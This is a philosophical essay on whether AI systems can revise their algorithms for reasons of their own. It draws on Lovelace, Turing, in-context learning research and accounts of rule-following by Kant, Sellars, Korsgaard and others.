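# The objection that machines only execute algorithms and cannot revise them for reasons of their own

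## The objection and its first versions

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs, and a computer carries out an algorithm, a finite procedure in which the current state and input determine each step. Long division is an algorithm, and so is the far longer procedure that turns a question typed to a chatbot into an answer. An old objection starts from this fact. Critics say that people can ask what a procedure is for and change it when it stops serving that purpose, while a machine keeps following it. They conclude that machines lack general intelligence, meaning broad competence across many kinds of task, including new ones.

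Against today's systems the argument runs like this:

1. A current AI system's behaviour is the execution of an algorithm that others fixed.
2. The system cannot rework that algorithm on the basis of the reasons for executing it.
3. General intelligence requires that ability.

So current AI systems lack general intelligence.

Critics seldom state the whole argument, and most of the versions below give only part of it. The conclusion follows from (2) and (3) alone. (1) makes (2) seem obvious, since it is hard to see how a system could rework an algorithm that other people fixed. But "others fixed it" combines two claims, that other people made the procedure and that it stays as they made it. Most people got their habits of reasoning from parents and schools, and nobody infers from this alone that they can't change them. So one can accept (1) and still deny (2). One can also doubt (1) but accept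 (2) after watching systems fail at the kind of revision it describes. Whether (3) is true depends heavily on what one means by general intelligence, and a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, denies that intelligence requires autonomy.

The word "algorithm" also covers several things in the systems that critics now mostly have in mind, which are language models, programs that produce text (including computer code and commands to other programs) one small piece at a time. At the core of each is a neural network, a very large body of simple arithmetic whose results depend on a great many stored numbers called weights. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It runs the network on huge numbers of examples and adjusts the weights to improve a score, such as how well the network predicts the next word of a text.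 The weights normally stay unchanged while people use the model, but the context changes. The context is the text and other input available to the model while it produces an answer, including whatever it has written so far. Around the model there is usually a scaffold, an ordinary program that gives it tools and memory and calls it repeatedly until a job is done. A critic who says that the system cannot rework "its algorithm" might mean the training procedure, the arithmetic with its fixed weights, the scaffold, or a working method held temporarily in the context, and the claim could be true of only some of these.

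### The clerk and the late post

A clerk in a housing office ranks applications by date of arrival, a rule the office chose because it is fair to serve people in the order they apply. One morning she hears that the post from one district sat in a depot for a week. Applicants there sent their forms as promptly as everyone else but would now drop down the list. Without being told to, she goes by the postmark for that district instead. She changes the rule because, given the delay, following it to the letter would defeat its purpose.

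Philosophers use "reason" in two senses. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, and the delay counted in favour of changing the ranking whether or not the clerk knew about it. A motivating reason is the consideration that an agent actually acts on. For this clerk the two coincide. If she had changed the ranking because her cousin lives in the district, she would have produced the same list, and the delay would still have been a good reason for the change, but not her reason. The argument requires both senses, because there must be a good reason for the change and the system must make the change for that reason.

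To match the clerk, a machine must do more than produce the corrected list. A programmer who foresaw postal trouble could include a clause telling the program to use postmarks whenever a district's post is late, and a very simple sorting program would then produce the same list. Her instructions had no such clause, so a fair comparison has to leave it out of the machine's instructions too.

The change also has to depend on the point of the rule, and one can check this by varying the point. Suppose the office went by arrival dates only because its own date stamp is legible and postmarks often are not. Then the delay is no reason to switch, and a system that switches anyway was responding to news of a delay rather than to what the rule was for. The system also has to raise the question itself, as the clerk did when she heard about the depot and saw that it bore on her list. Asking a system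 whether the delay should affect its ranking already tells it that the delay might matter. It is less clear whether the machine must also keep what it has worked out. One would expect the clerk to look at postmarks the next time the depot backs up, and a clerk who had to work it out afresh every time would lack something.

She never questions fairness itself, a standard she took over from the office and left in place. A critic may also want a machine to be able to judge and replace the standard, but that is a much stronger demand, and many good clerks never meet it in their working lives. It is easy to start by asking a machine to do what she did and end up insisting on the stronger demand.

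Two better-known objections, one about understanding and one about consciousness, are close to this one. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) summarises John Searle's Chinese room (1980), in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook and passes out answers that look like a native speaker's. Searle claims that nothing there understands Chinese, and he could say the same if the rulebook included directions for its own revision. In SciTechDaily's *Why AI May Never Reach Human Intelligence*, the computer scientist Peter Denning similarly objects that current language models manipulate words without knowing what the words mean. Objections about consciousness concern experience; Egginton (2023), in *Why Kant Wouldn't Fear AI*, allows that a machine makes decisions only if it senses the world physically and experiences the difference between that and its code. Other people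 can at least partly test for the clerk's ability without settling what she understands or feels.

### Descartes, Lovelace and Turing

In part five of the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), René Descartes imagined machines built to look and move like people and offered two tests for telling them apart from us. The first test was speech. Such a machine might cry out when touched in a particular place, but it could not arrange its words to answer whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can. Chatbots make it doubtful that this test still works. The second test, action, is closer to the objection discussed here. Descartes thought a machine might do many things as well as we do or better but would fail at others, and those failures would show that it acted from the arrangement of its parts and not from knowledge. He argued, in the translation that *Descartes's Method for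 Certainty of Knowledge* reprints, that "reason is an universal instrument", available on every occasion, whereas a machine's organs need a particular arrangement for each particular action. He concluded that no machine could hold enough arrangements for everything that happens in life.

Applied to the housing office, the argument is that the builder installs one lever for arrival dates, another for late post and a third for a flood in the sorting room, and eventually runs out of levers. This is an early argument for (3), on the grounds that an agent that can only do what someone has arranged for will not cope with a wide enough range of situations. It assumes that a machine needs a separate arrangement for each task. A machine that takes its instructions as input does not need this, and Charles Babbage designed one two centuries later.

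In 1843, Ada Lovelace published a set of notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that he never completed. It would have read its instructions from punched cards. Lovelace wanted to prevent exaggerated ideas of its powers, but she added that people tend to undervalue a new thing once they find they have overrated it. She wrote that the Engine would not produce ideas of its own but could "do whatever we know how to order it to perform." It could follow analysis, she said, but could not anticipate any truth.

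Later in the same note, Lovelace wrote that the Engine could put one formula in place of another and could change its processes at any moment on the occurrence of "any specified contingency". Most people who repeat her sentence leave this out. The Engine could therefore have switched from arrival dates to postmarks if somebody had specified late post as the contingency. She denied that it could come up with the contingency itself, as the clerk did.

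Turing (1950) gave the classic reply in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that the machines of her day could think for themselves, but this lack of evidence did not show that they could not. He added that the Engine was a universal computer. If any machine that works in discrete steps can think for itself, the Engine could have mimicked it, given enough storage and speed and a suitable program.

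Turing then turned to variants of her remark. One was that a machine can never do anything really new. He answered that nobody can be certain that his own original work was not the growth of a seed planted by teaching, or the effect of following well-known general principles. Another was that machines never surprise us. He answered that they surprised him constantly, and he attributed the contrary view to the mistaken assumption that a mind presented with a fact grasps all of its consequences at once. This second answer barely addresses the argument about reasons, because a sorting program can surprise its author and still be unable to change its sorting for a reason. Turing himself expected the critic to attribute the surprise to a creative act by the person surprised.

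Turing's remarks on learning are more useful. He suggested programming something like a child's mind instead of an adult's, then educating it, partly by rewards and punishments and partly by orders in a symbolic language. The teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine, so Turing found it strange to maintain that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He also imagined the machine holding instructions about its own methods, such as one to drop a method once another has proved quicker. The teacher would supply some of these instructions, and the machine might produce others itself by induction from experience. Elsewhere in the paper he wrote that a machine could observe the results of its own behaviour and modify its programs "so as to achieve some purpose more effectively", and he expected this in the near future.

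This is close to the clerk's case. There is evidence that a method serves its purpose poorly, and the method changes. Turing left open where the purpose comes from, and he did not ask whether the machine would change the method *for* that reason or would merely be built so that the change follows.

Turing dealt separately with an argument that starts from people. According to this argument, no set of rules can cover every situation (his example is a traffic light that shows red and green together), so people do not live by complete rules and therefore are not machines. Turing replied by distinguishing rules of conduct, which a person can act on and be conscious of, from laws of behaviour, which are the laws of nature as they apply to a human body. A lack of complete rules of conduct is no evidence against complete laws of behaviour. The distinction counts against a hasty reading of (1). The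 clerk's rule about arrival dates was a rule of conduct, and she changed it without changing any law that governs her nerves. Before concluding anything from the fact that a computer's algorithm is fixed, one has to know whether the algorithm is more like a rule of conduct or a law of behaviour.

### Recent versions

Lovelace still has defenders, including Halpern, whose essay *No Ghost in the Machine* appeared in *The American Scholar*. He reads her sentence as making two claims: a computer can do only what we know how to instruct it to do, and it can do all of that. The second claim is meant to explain why computers keep doing impressive things without thinking. On his account, each new feat shows that people have found a better algorithm, and the machine executes human thought that programmers have "canned". Halpern complains that Turing made much of the absence of the word "only" from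 her sentence, and correctly points out that Turing later paraphrased her as if the word were there.

But Halpern makes a concession when he discusses robots. He writes that whatever a robot does, it does because its program caused it to, whether or not the programmer intended it, and that with enough layers of processing, the system's behavior may become impossible to foresee. His claim has shifted from machines doing only "what we know how to order" to machines doing only "what the program causes". This second claim is true of every program, including one that has learned to do something its programmer could not, and it does not settle whether a program can rework its methods for a reason.

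CounterPunch's *Why AI Doesn't Think, Cannot Reason, Isn't Intelligent* (July 2026), an opinion piece by someone who has programmed multi-step procedures, puts the objection more bluntly, saying that "AI is neither deciding what to do nor how to do it." It argues that humans have written all of that out, and that what looks like reasoning is reasoning that human coders put there. It compares AI to a car that someone aims at a cliff with a stone on the accelerator, and says that the person drove it over, not the car. This is a fair account of the essay's other example, a program of three hundred hand-written steps, but it is wrong about how a language model works. People wrote the training algorithm and chose the data, but nobody wrote out the steps by which the trained network answers a given question. The car comparison is also about who deserves the credit or blame for a process once it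 is under way. It persuades partly because a car with a stone on the pedal plainly can't change course for a reason, but whether AI can do so is the question in dispute.

The closest scholarly argument is in Jaeger's *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023), which lists seven minimum requirements for general intelligence. Jaeger thinks people can formalise three of them, at least in part: reasoning, problem solving and learning. He thinks algorithms cannot deal with the other four: using common sense, handling ambiguous situations, creating new representations of what one knows, and "autonomously defining and adjusting goals". He argues that an algorithm's goals always ultimately come from outside, even where the software picks among tasks without direct human intervention. Living things differ because they build and maintain their own bodies, and so have a goal, staying alive,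 that nobody gave them. Unlike the three-step argument above, his conclusion covers all purely algorithmic systems, not only current ones.

Jaeger's requirement is about goals, while the clerk's case is about reasons. A system can have its own goals without being able to revise a method for reasons, and the reverse is also possible. On Jaeger's account, which explicitly requires no cognition or intention, a bacterium swimming towards food is an agent with its own goals, but it could not do what the clerk did. The clerk got her standard of fairness from her employer and acted on the office's behalf throughout. Even a proof that no algorithm can set its own goals would therefore leave open whether an algorithm can rework a method in the light of a goal it was given. Such a proof would bear more directly on the stronger demand that a system be able to revise the standard as well. But a goal's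 outside origin doesn't settle that question either, since children take most of their first standards from other people and later drop some of them.

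## What stays fixed and what changes when an AI system runs

Suppose the housing office gives the clerk's job, with the same instructions, to a language model. A scaffold passes it the day's forms and messages, including the news about the district whose post was held up. The model writes "for that district, go by the postmark" and produces a list ranked that way. Experiments would be needed to show whether current models would do this unasked. But we can already ask what would have changed in the system if one did, and the answer bears on premise (1), that the system executes an algorithm that others fixed.

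### The layers of a running system

The lowest level is the processor's instructions, small operations such as adding two numbers or copying one from memory, which carry out the network's arithmetic. Almost all current language models are transformers, networks that turn each piece of text (a token) into a list of numbers and pass the lists through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward layer then works on each token's numbers separately. The program runs the whole stack to get one new token, adds it to the text, and repeats. It often picks the token by a weighted random draw, and one can treat the random number as another input.

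| Layer | What can change it | When | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor instructions | A new chip design | Between generations of hardware | The manufacturer |
| Network arithmetic | A new model design | Before training | The developer's engineers |
| Weights | The training algorithm | Before release, and again for a new version | The developer chooses when to train and on what; the algorithm computes the numbers |
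| Context | Users, the scaffold and the model's own output | At every step | Users and the scaffold at first, then also the model's output |
| Scaffold | Edits to its code | Usually between jobs | Its programmers |
| Stored memory | Notes saved by the scaffold | During or after a job | Programmers set what the system may save; the model's output supplies the content |
| Training algorithm | Edits to its code | Between training runs | The developer's researchers |
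| Objective | A new choice of score | Between training runs | The developer's researchers |

Developers choose to keep an ordinary deployed model's weights fixed during use, and the model does not edit its own code. Some experimental systems do edit their own code, and *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) tests transformers with an added mechanism that changes weights while the network is running.

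In the housing office, only the context changed. It grew when the scaffold added the message about the depot, and again when the model wrote its sentence about postmarks. That sentence then became an input to every later step, just as the office's own instructions were. The change lasts as long as the conversation does. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) calls this kind of adaptation ephemeral and contrasts it with continual learning, which persists. A scaffold can preserve some of the change by saving a note such as "check for postal delays before ranking" and adding it to tomorrow's context. The system would then go about the list differently with the same weights.

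The objective is the score that training improves. It shaped the weights, but a model working through a list of applications does not compute it. The goal in the office's instructions is a separate piece of text in the context, which the office can replace by typing another sentence.

### A fixed machine that runs any program

In 1936 Turing described an abstract machine with a finite table of rules and an endless tape. At each step the machine reads one symbol on the tape, and the table determines what it writes there, which state it goes into and which way the tape moves. Turing showed that a single machine with a fixed table can do the job of any other. This universal machine reads a description of another machine from its tape and then does whatever that machine would do. Ordinary computers work on the same principle. The circuits stay fixed, and the program is stored in memory as data,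 where it can be edited by another program or by itself.

A program can rewrite its own instructions. Suppose instruction 7 of a program reads "sort by arrival date", and instruction 3 reads "if there is news of late post, overwrite instruction 7 with *sort by postmark*". A second program, an interpreter, can store the first program's text in a table and keep its data and a marker for the next instruction. The interpreter repeats one loop, in which it looks up the marked instruction, carries it out and moves the marker. When it reaches instruction 3 and there is news of late post, it changes row 7 of the table. The interpreter's own instructions never change, but after each loop the table, data and marker match the self-modifying program at the same stage, so the two programs always give the same output.

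The argument holds even if the first program rewrites every line of itself. It also covers edits from outside, which the interpreter can take as input, and training, in which a fixed program edits the weights as data. Using the interpreter takes some extra time and memory.

So whatever a self-modifying program can compute, a program that never modifies itself can compute too. Self-modification would not let current AI systems compute anything new, so if they lack something the clerk has, the reason must be something else. Even a program that rewrites all of its own code runs on an interpreter or processor whose rules stay fixed, so having fixed rules at some level doesn't show that a system is rigid.

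Transformers can serve as the interpreter. In *Ask, and it shall be given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) constructed a single finite transformer and proved that for every computable function there is a prompt that makes it compute that function. The prompt lists the instructions of a simple two-tape machine, such as moving left, writing a 1 or jumping to another instruction if the current symbol is 0. The transformer records each step in a chain of thought, the intermediate text before the answer, and works out the machine's current state from that record. It can't have stored all the functions, because there are infinitely many of them, and the prompt can't just list the answers, because there can be infinitely many inputs. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and needs the chain of thought, since without one a transformer can't compute some very simple functions.

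*A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that a transformer with fixed weights can imitate a range of other neural networks whose weights are written into its prompt. Editing those weights in the prompt changes the imitated network.

These existence proofs concern networks designed for the purpose, but Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, used an existing model, a version of Meta's Llama 4. They took a universal system of 1,857 rules, each of which reads two symbols at the front of a string and adds one or two at the end. An automated search found a single prompt under which the model applied every rule correctly, with its weights frozen and its random draws switched off. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) had already done the same for 2,027 rules with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, in *Autoregressive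 Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Such a model can run any algorithm if the string can grow without limit, which is not possible on a real computer.

Lewandowski and colleagues then got untrained networks with random weights to apply all 1,857 rules, after training two other networks to translate the incoming and outgoing symbols. This makes universality seem easy to achieve, since a network with random weights has the same computing power in principle as a trained one, yet nobody would give it a housing list. The researchers infer that when a language model fails at a task, the fault lies in the prompt, not in a limit on what the model can compute. This is right as a claim about what is possible in principle, but it does little to answer the objection, because the researchers had to set up a search to find the prompt. A critic can agree that some prompt would make the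 model go by postmarks and still doubt that it would ever do so when the prompt only reports a delay.

### Turing on how a machine's rules can change

Turing saw that a learning machine might seem like a contradiction. A machine's rules of operation should describe completely how it will react, whatever has happened to it before. Such rules hold for all time, so it is hard to see how learning could change them.

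Turing accepted that the rules that completely describe a machine's operation can't change. He said that the rules that change when a machine learns are less pretentious ones, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States without explaining it. Presumably he meant that ordinary laws change under a constitution that sets out how to make them. The Constitution can itself change, but only by a procedure that it lays down.

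Turing gives an example with both kinds of rule. The machine stores propositions and classes some of them as well established. Its builder makes it a permanent rule that the machine carries out any imperative that enters that class. When the teacher says "Do your homework now," the machine stores the fact that the teacher said so, combines it with the stored proposition that everything the teacher says is true, arrives at the imperative and starts on the homework. That imperative may apply for only one evening. Turing remarks that such imperatives are expressed within the system but are not part of its rules. The instruction to drop a slower method is of the same kind.

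Language models fit this pattern fairly well. The weights and the arithmetic are permanent, and the sentence about postmarks is a temporary rule. But Turing's builder knows exactly when an imperative takes effect, while nobody specified when a sentence in a model's context will govern its later output. This makes the model harder to predict, because it can write the sentence about postmarks and still rank by arrival date.

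*Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (Estrada, 2017) quotes a 1947 lecture in which Turing grants that acting like a machine has become "synonymous with lack of adaptability". He blames the small storage of earlier machines, which left no question of their having any discretion. He also asks for fair play: a mathematician has had a long training, which he compares to putting instruction tables into a machine, so one shouldn't expect a machine to build up a great many tables on its own. The point about storage is a good one, since a device with room for only one rule can't hold an alternative to it. The plea for fair play helps less here, because it answers people who demand great originality from a machine, and the clerk's switch to postmarks took very little originality.

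### A fixed rule that yields a new method

Language models can often pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as learning in which the weights stay frozen and only the network's intermediate results change as it processes the prompt. A case small enough to work out by hand shows how a network can do this with frozen weights.

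The prompt contains two examples, x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, and the task is to predict y for x = 3. We assume that y = wx for some unknown number w, and start with w = 0. The usual way to improve w is gradient descent, which moves w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, a measure of how wrong the current w is. Here the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, ½Σ(wx − y)². Its gradient, the rate at which the loss increases with w, is Σ(wx − y)x.

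At w = 0 the gradient is (0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2 = −10. With a step size of 0.1, the new value is w = 0 − 0.1·(−10) = 1, which is halfway to 2, the value that fits the examples exactly. The prediction for x = 3 is now 3, and the correct answer is 6.

The same prediction is available without ever storing a w. Multiply each example's y by its x and by the new input 3, add up the results and multiply by 0.1:

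0.1 · (2·1·3 + 4·2·3) = 0.1 · (6 + 24) = 3

A linear attention layer, a simplified form of the attention layer in a transformer, can compute this sum. It scores each example by multiplying the new input, 3, by the example's x. Then it multiplies each score by the example's y and adds up the results. The layer's weights determine which numbers are used for the scores and which are added up. They also contain the factor 0.1, but nothing about this particular task. If the prompt contains the examples (1, −1) and (2, −2) instead, the same weights give −1.5, which matches the rule y = −½x.

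A second layer can take a second step. The first layer also replaces each example's y with the remaining error, which is 2 − 1 = 1 for the first example and 4 − 2 = 2 for the second. The second layer then adds 0.1 · (1·1·3 + 2·2·3) = 1.5 to the prediction, bringing it to 4.5, the same value as after two steps of gradient descent. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to 6.

The construction comes from *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022), which averages the loss over the examples instead of summing it. This only rescales the step size. The researchers also tested whether training would produce such weights by itself. They trained single linear attention layers on a stream of these tasks, with ten numbers in each input. Each task had a new hidden rule, so the weights could not simply store the answers. On 10,000 test tasks,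 the trained layer's predictions agreed almost perfectly with those of one gradient step. After a rescaling, its weights matched the hand-made ones. When the inputs went outside the range used in training, the layer and gradient descent became inaccurate together.

Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and behaved like a variant of it that also transforms the inputs at each step. Von Oswald and colleagues studied small transformers and simple regression (fitting a formula to data), and they expect their results to explain only a limited part of what large models do. Even for regression, there is a rival account. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) describes an earlier comparison in which a trained 12-layer transformer was closer to Newton's method, which needs fewer steps, than to gradient descent. Researchers on both sides think training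 produced a learning procedure that no programmer had written into the network.

The prediction 3 has several correct explanations, each at its own level of description. Circuits switched on and off, a network multiplied and added numbers, and a system fitted a line to two examples and used it to predict a third point. The network's weights stay fixed in the second account, while w changes from 0 to 1 in the third. These accounts are compatible, just as a law of behaviour in Turing's sense is compatible with a rule of conduct. But a high-level account is acceptable only if it predicts what the machine does when conditions change, which is why it matters that the trained layer and gradient descent failed on the same inputs.

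A critic can correctly object that only the line is new. The layer always takes the same kind of step and always counts squared errors, and no pair of examples could change that. The same is ordinarily true of anyone who revises a method under a standard. The clerk switched from arrival dates to postmarks but kept the same standard of fairness. The layer is far simpler than the clerk and does not weigh reasons, but it still shows that fixed weights do not imply a fixed way of dealing with the task.

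### How much a prompt can change

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, generalised the link between a prompt and a change of weights. Let *a* be what an attention layer passes on for the current token when the context is missing, and *a′* what it passes on when the context is there. The next layer multiplies this by its weights *W*. If all three were single numbers, say *W* = 4, *a* = 2 and *a′* = 3, the context would raise the result from 8 to 12, and so would removing the context and changing *W* to 6. For real layers, where *a* is a list of numbers and *W* a grid, the smallest change that does the job is

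Δ*W* = *W*(*a′* − *a*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the outputs agreed to about one part in a million whether the network was given the context or had its weights altered instead. If the first block starts from w = 0 and uses the weights from the worked example, the formula gives w = 1, the same result as the gradient step.

A critic who says that a prompt can't alter the algorithm because the weights stay fixed therefore has to account for an exact equivalence to a network whose weights do change. But Dherin and colleagues stress that the weight change is "never performed on the hardware", and that the equivalence holds for any prompt, even with untrained weights. The equivalence alone can't show that a network is learning. To test for learning, they compared the implied weight changes with ordinary training on the same examples. Both reduced the error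 in much the same way and changed the weights in similar directions, though again only in small regression models. The implied weights also differ for every token the network processes, so a context doesn't amount to one new set of weights, although a single set can approximate its effect. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the result to more realistic transformer blocks and also tested it on simple regression.

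A more damaging objection is that the prompt may only select an existing method, not create a new one. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, modelled the training text as a mixture of many tasks and concluded that the examples in a prompt do more to identify the task than to teach it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly describes the process as activating the right part of what the weights already hold. On this view, the model selects from procedures that other people, or their training algorithm, supplied.

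*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) distinguishes between a model's ability to retrieve a task it trained on and its ability to learn a new one. In the worked example, a network trained only on w = 2 and w = 5 could retrieve whichever fits better, but it would have to learn a new task to handle w = 3.7. The layers that von Oswald and colleagues trained could learn new tasks within one very narrow family. The evidence for full language models is less clear. *In-Context Learning for Diagram Code Generation* (2026) summarises findings from 2025 that in-context learning fails when a model can't retrieve a relevant type of task from its training, and that more varied training helps it go beyond the types it has seen. A model's ability to learn a new method therefore seems to depend on how far that method is from its training data.

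The clerk only switched from one familiar way of dating an application to another, so her case needs less novelty than this debate might suggest. A system that can only choose among methods it already has could do the same, provided it chose on the right grounds.

### Where the algorithm is fixed

When a deployed language model runs, its arithmetic and weights form a procedure that others fixed in advance, and this procedure determines each step from the context and the random draws. So (1) is true of the procedure, but it is false of the system's method for handling a task, because that method depends on the context, and the system's own output keeps adding to the context.

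Claim (2) therefore also has two readings. It could mean that the system cannot revise its lowest-level rules while it runs. That is true of an ordinary deployed model, but the same is true of an interpreter running a program that rewrites itself completely. Or it could mean that the system cannot revise its method for a task. Fixed weights are no evidence for that, so we have to observe what the system does when it encounters a reason to change its method.

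Fixed weights do impose one limit. Whether a model uses a message about late post, and how much it infers from it, depends on its weights. If the model overlooks the message, a user can point this out and the model may correct its list, but the next conversation begins with the same weights and the same tendency to overlook such messages. A saved note helps only if the model, with those weights, acts on it.

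## Following a rule and acting for a reason

A language model can change its method for a task while its weights stay the same. Premise (2), that the system cannot rework its algorithm on the basis of the reasons for executing it, is therefore a claim about how such changes come about. To assess it, we need to know when a change of method counts as made for a reason. Philosophers have mostly studied this question with people in mind, and they disagree about how much is required.

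### Three ways to match a rule

Forms dropped through the housing office's letter slot land in a tray, each on top of the last. Gravity alone keeps the pile in order of arrival, which is the order the office wants, and nothing in the tray represents the rule that forms should be kept in that order.

A temporary worker reads "rank by date of arrival" on a card and lists the items in a pile by their date stamps. The pile is already in that order, but he gets the order of his list from the card, so a different rule on the card would change his list without changing the pile. He can also make a mistake, which Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, treat as a mark of following a rule. They call a falling rock merely rule-governed because it can't make a mistake about gravity, whereas a diner can miscalculate a tip. Still, the worker may not know why the office wants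 the list in that order, in which case he wouldn't see why late post mattered.

Stanislav Petrov did understand what his rule was for. Seo and Thorson describe how he was on duty at a Soviet early-warning system in September 1983 when its computers reported five missiles coming from the United States. His orders were to pass any such report to his superiors at once. He reported a malfunction instead, because he doubted that the alert could have passed all 28 or 29 required checks so quickly, and the radar operators had reported no launch. The order existed to warn of real attacks, and he had reason to think this wasn't one. He wasn't sure he had been right until about 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

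A critic can grant that a language model, like the temporary worker, responds to new instructions, since adding them to its context changes its output. Under premise (2), however, the model cannot act for reasons of its own, as Petrov did.

The difference between the tray and the worker goes back at least to Kant's *Groundlaying toward the Metaphysics of Morals*. He wrote that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being has the capacity "to act according to the representation of laws". Another passage bears on the difference between the worker and Petrov. Kant held that a morally good action must not only conform to the moral law but also be done for the law's sake. Otherwise the conformity is "only very contingent and precarious", because some other motive will sometimes produce lawful actions and sometimes unlawful ones. Kant was writing about morality, but his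 reasoning also applies to a housing list, since the temporary worker's lists are fair only as long as the post runs on time.

Rule-following cannot begin with representing a rule, however, as the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars explained in "Some Reflections on Language Games" (1954). If children learned their first language by obeying its rules, they would have to understand a statement of the rules, and for that they would already need a language. Sellars therefore described a kind of behaviour between accidental conformity and obedience, which he called pattern-governed. Auerbach, in *Sellars on Following a Rule*, quotes a later definition, on which the behaviour shows a pattern because the tendency to produce it "has been selectively reinforced", and not because the person behaving that way intends the pattern. A child says "red" in front of red things because adults encourage it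 and correct mistakes. The adults already know the rule, but the child can state it and try to comply with it only later.

A trained language model fits this definition closely, since training reinforces whatever improves its score. This supports critics who think models display patterns without following rules. But every child starts the same way, so we can't conclude from this training that a model gets no further.

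### What understanding the rule might add

Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) gives one account of what the temporary worker lacks. Korsgaard argues that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it, and that the impulse gives a person a reason only if she can endorse acting on it after reflection. She decides this partly by considering what Korsgaard calls a practical identity, a description under which she values herself, such as being a good friend or a fair official. The clerk is inclined by habit to go by the date stamp, but she asks whether it is any reason, this week, to put one family below another, and as a fair official she can't agree that it is. The temporary worker has the rule in mind but never asks that question. People act without reflecting for most of the day, so the condition is plausible only if it requires the ability to step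 back, not a pause before every act.

In "What is Inference?" (2014), Paul Boghossian proposed a "taking condition" on inference, the step from some beliefs to another. A thinker infers a conclusion only if she takes her premises to support it and draws it because of that. He wanted to exclude cases where one thought merely sets off another. A depressive may think "I am having so much fun" and then, every time, "yet there is so much suffering in the world", without inferring the second thought from the first. By contrast, the clerk took the delay, together with the purpose of the rule, to support using postmarks. If the word "depot" had just made her think of postmarks, she would have reached the same list by association.

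This is a serious worry about language models. A model might write "go by the postmark" after a message about late post because such words often occur together in its training text. But it is hard to say what this taking consists in. If it is a further belief that these premises support this conclusion, the thinker seems to need another inference to apply that belief, which starts the infinite regress that Lewis Carroll made famous. Boghossian tried to explain the taking in terms of following a rule of inference, and he was inclined to think that nobody can analyse that idea any further. A critic who says that machines lack the taking needs a way to tell when it is absent, and an unanalysable notion doesn't provide one. The condition may also be too strong, since small children seem to draw conclusions before they have any view about what supports what.

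### Accounts that a machine could satisfy

Other philosophers start from what an agent would do if the reasons were different. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza took this approach to moral responsibility in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They ask whether the mechanism, the process that leads to an action, responds to reasons. Responsiveness combines receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, with reactivity, the capacity to turn recognised reasons into choices and actions. A smoker who sees why he should stop and still lights another cigarette is receptive but not very reactive.

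Fischer and Ravizza require receptivity to show an understandable pattern. If a system switches to postmarks when the post has sat in the depot for five or seven days but not six, it has no grasp of why delay matters, even if the actual delay was seven days and its list was right. They require much less of reactivity. The mechanism only has to act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in one possible situation, because they think a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any. Alfred Mele objected with the example of a man whose fear of going out is so strong that only a fire would get him to leave home. A ranking system could similarly ignore every delay until somebody added that the families concerned would be sleeping in the street. Such a system passes the weak test, but few people would say that it can revise its method for reasons. Judging (2) requires asking how wide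 a range of good reasons can change the list.

In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), Daniel Dennett distinguishes between having a reason and there being one. There are reasons why trees spread their branches, and natural selection favoured trees that did so, but the trees do not have those reasons. Dennett calls such reasons free-floating rationales. He describes much of what organisms and computers do as competence without comprehension. An adding machine, for example, can be perfect at arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is. A critic could argue that training may likewise have found good methods for good reasons that nothing in the trained system represents. But in Dennett's view, comprehension comes in degrees and consists of further competences, including the human ability to put reasons into words and challenge each other's. If he is right, a machine that could state the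 reason for a method, test that reason and drop the method once the reason failed would have at least some comprehension, and a critic would have to say which competence it still lacked.

Hooker and Kim (2019) reply most directly to the objection in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*. They define an action as behaviour that can be explained both by a mechanism, such as a brain or a circuit running an algorithm, and by reasons the agent gives. A mosquito's bite and a hiccup have only a mechanical explanation, while holding one's breath to stop the hiccups has both. The reasons needn't be good, but they must be coherent enough to explain the behaviour. Hooker's earlier version of the paper (2018) explicitly applies this definition to machines. Suppose I know my household robot's program so well that, given time and computing power, I could deduce everything it will do. It leaves the dishes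 unwashed, and I ask why. It answers that its joints are starting to rust, and that the mechanic told it to stay away from water until they have a rustproof coating. If conversations like this routinely make sense of what the robot does, Hooker thinks I can rationally regard it as an agent. By contrast, he reads Dennett's earlier work as considering a machine a candidate for agency only when its behaviour is too complex to explain mechanically.

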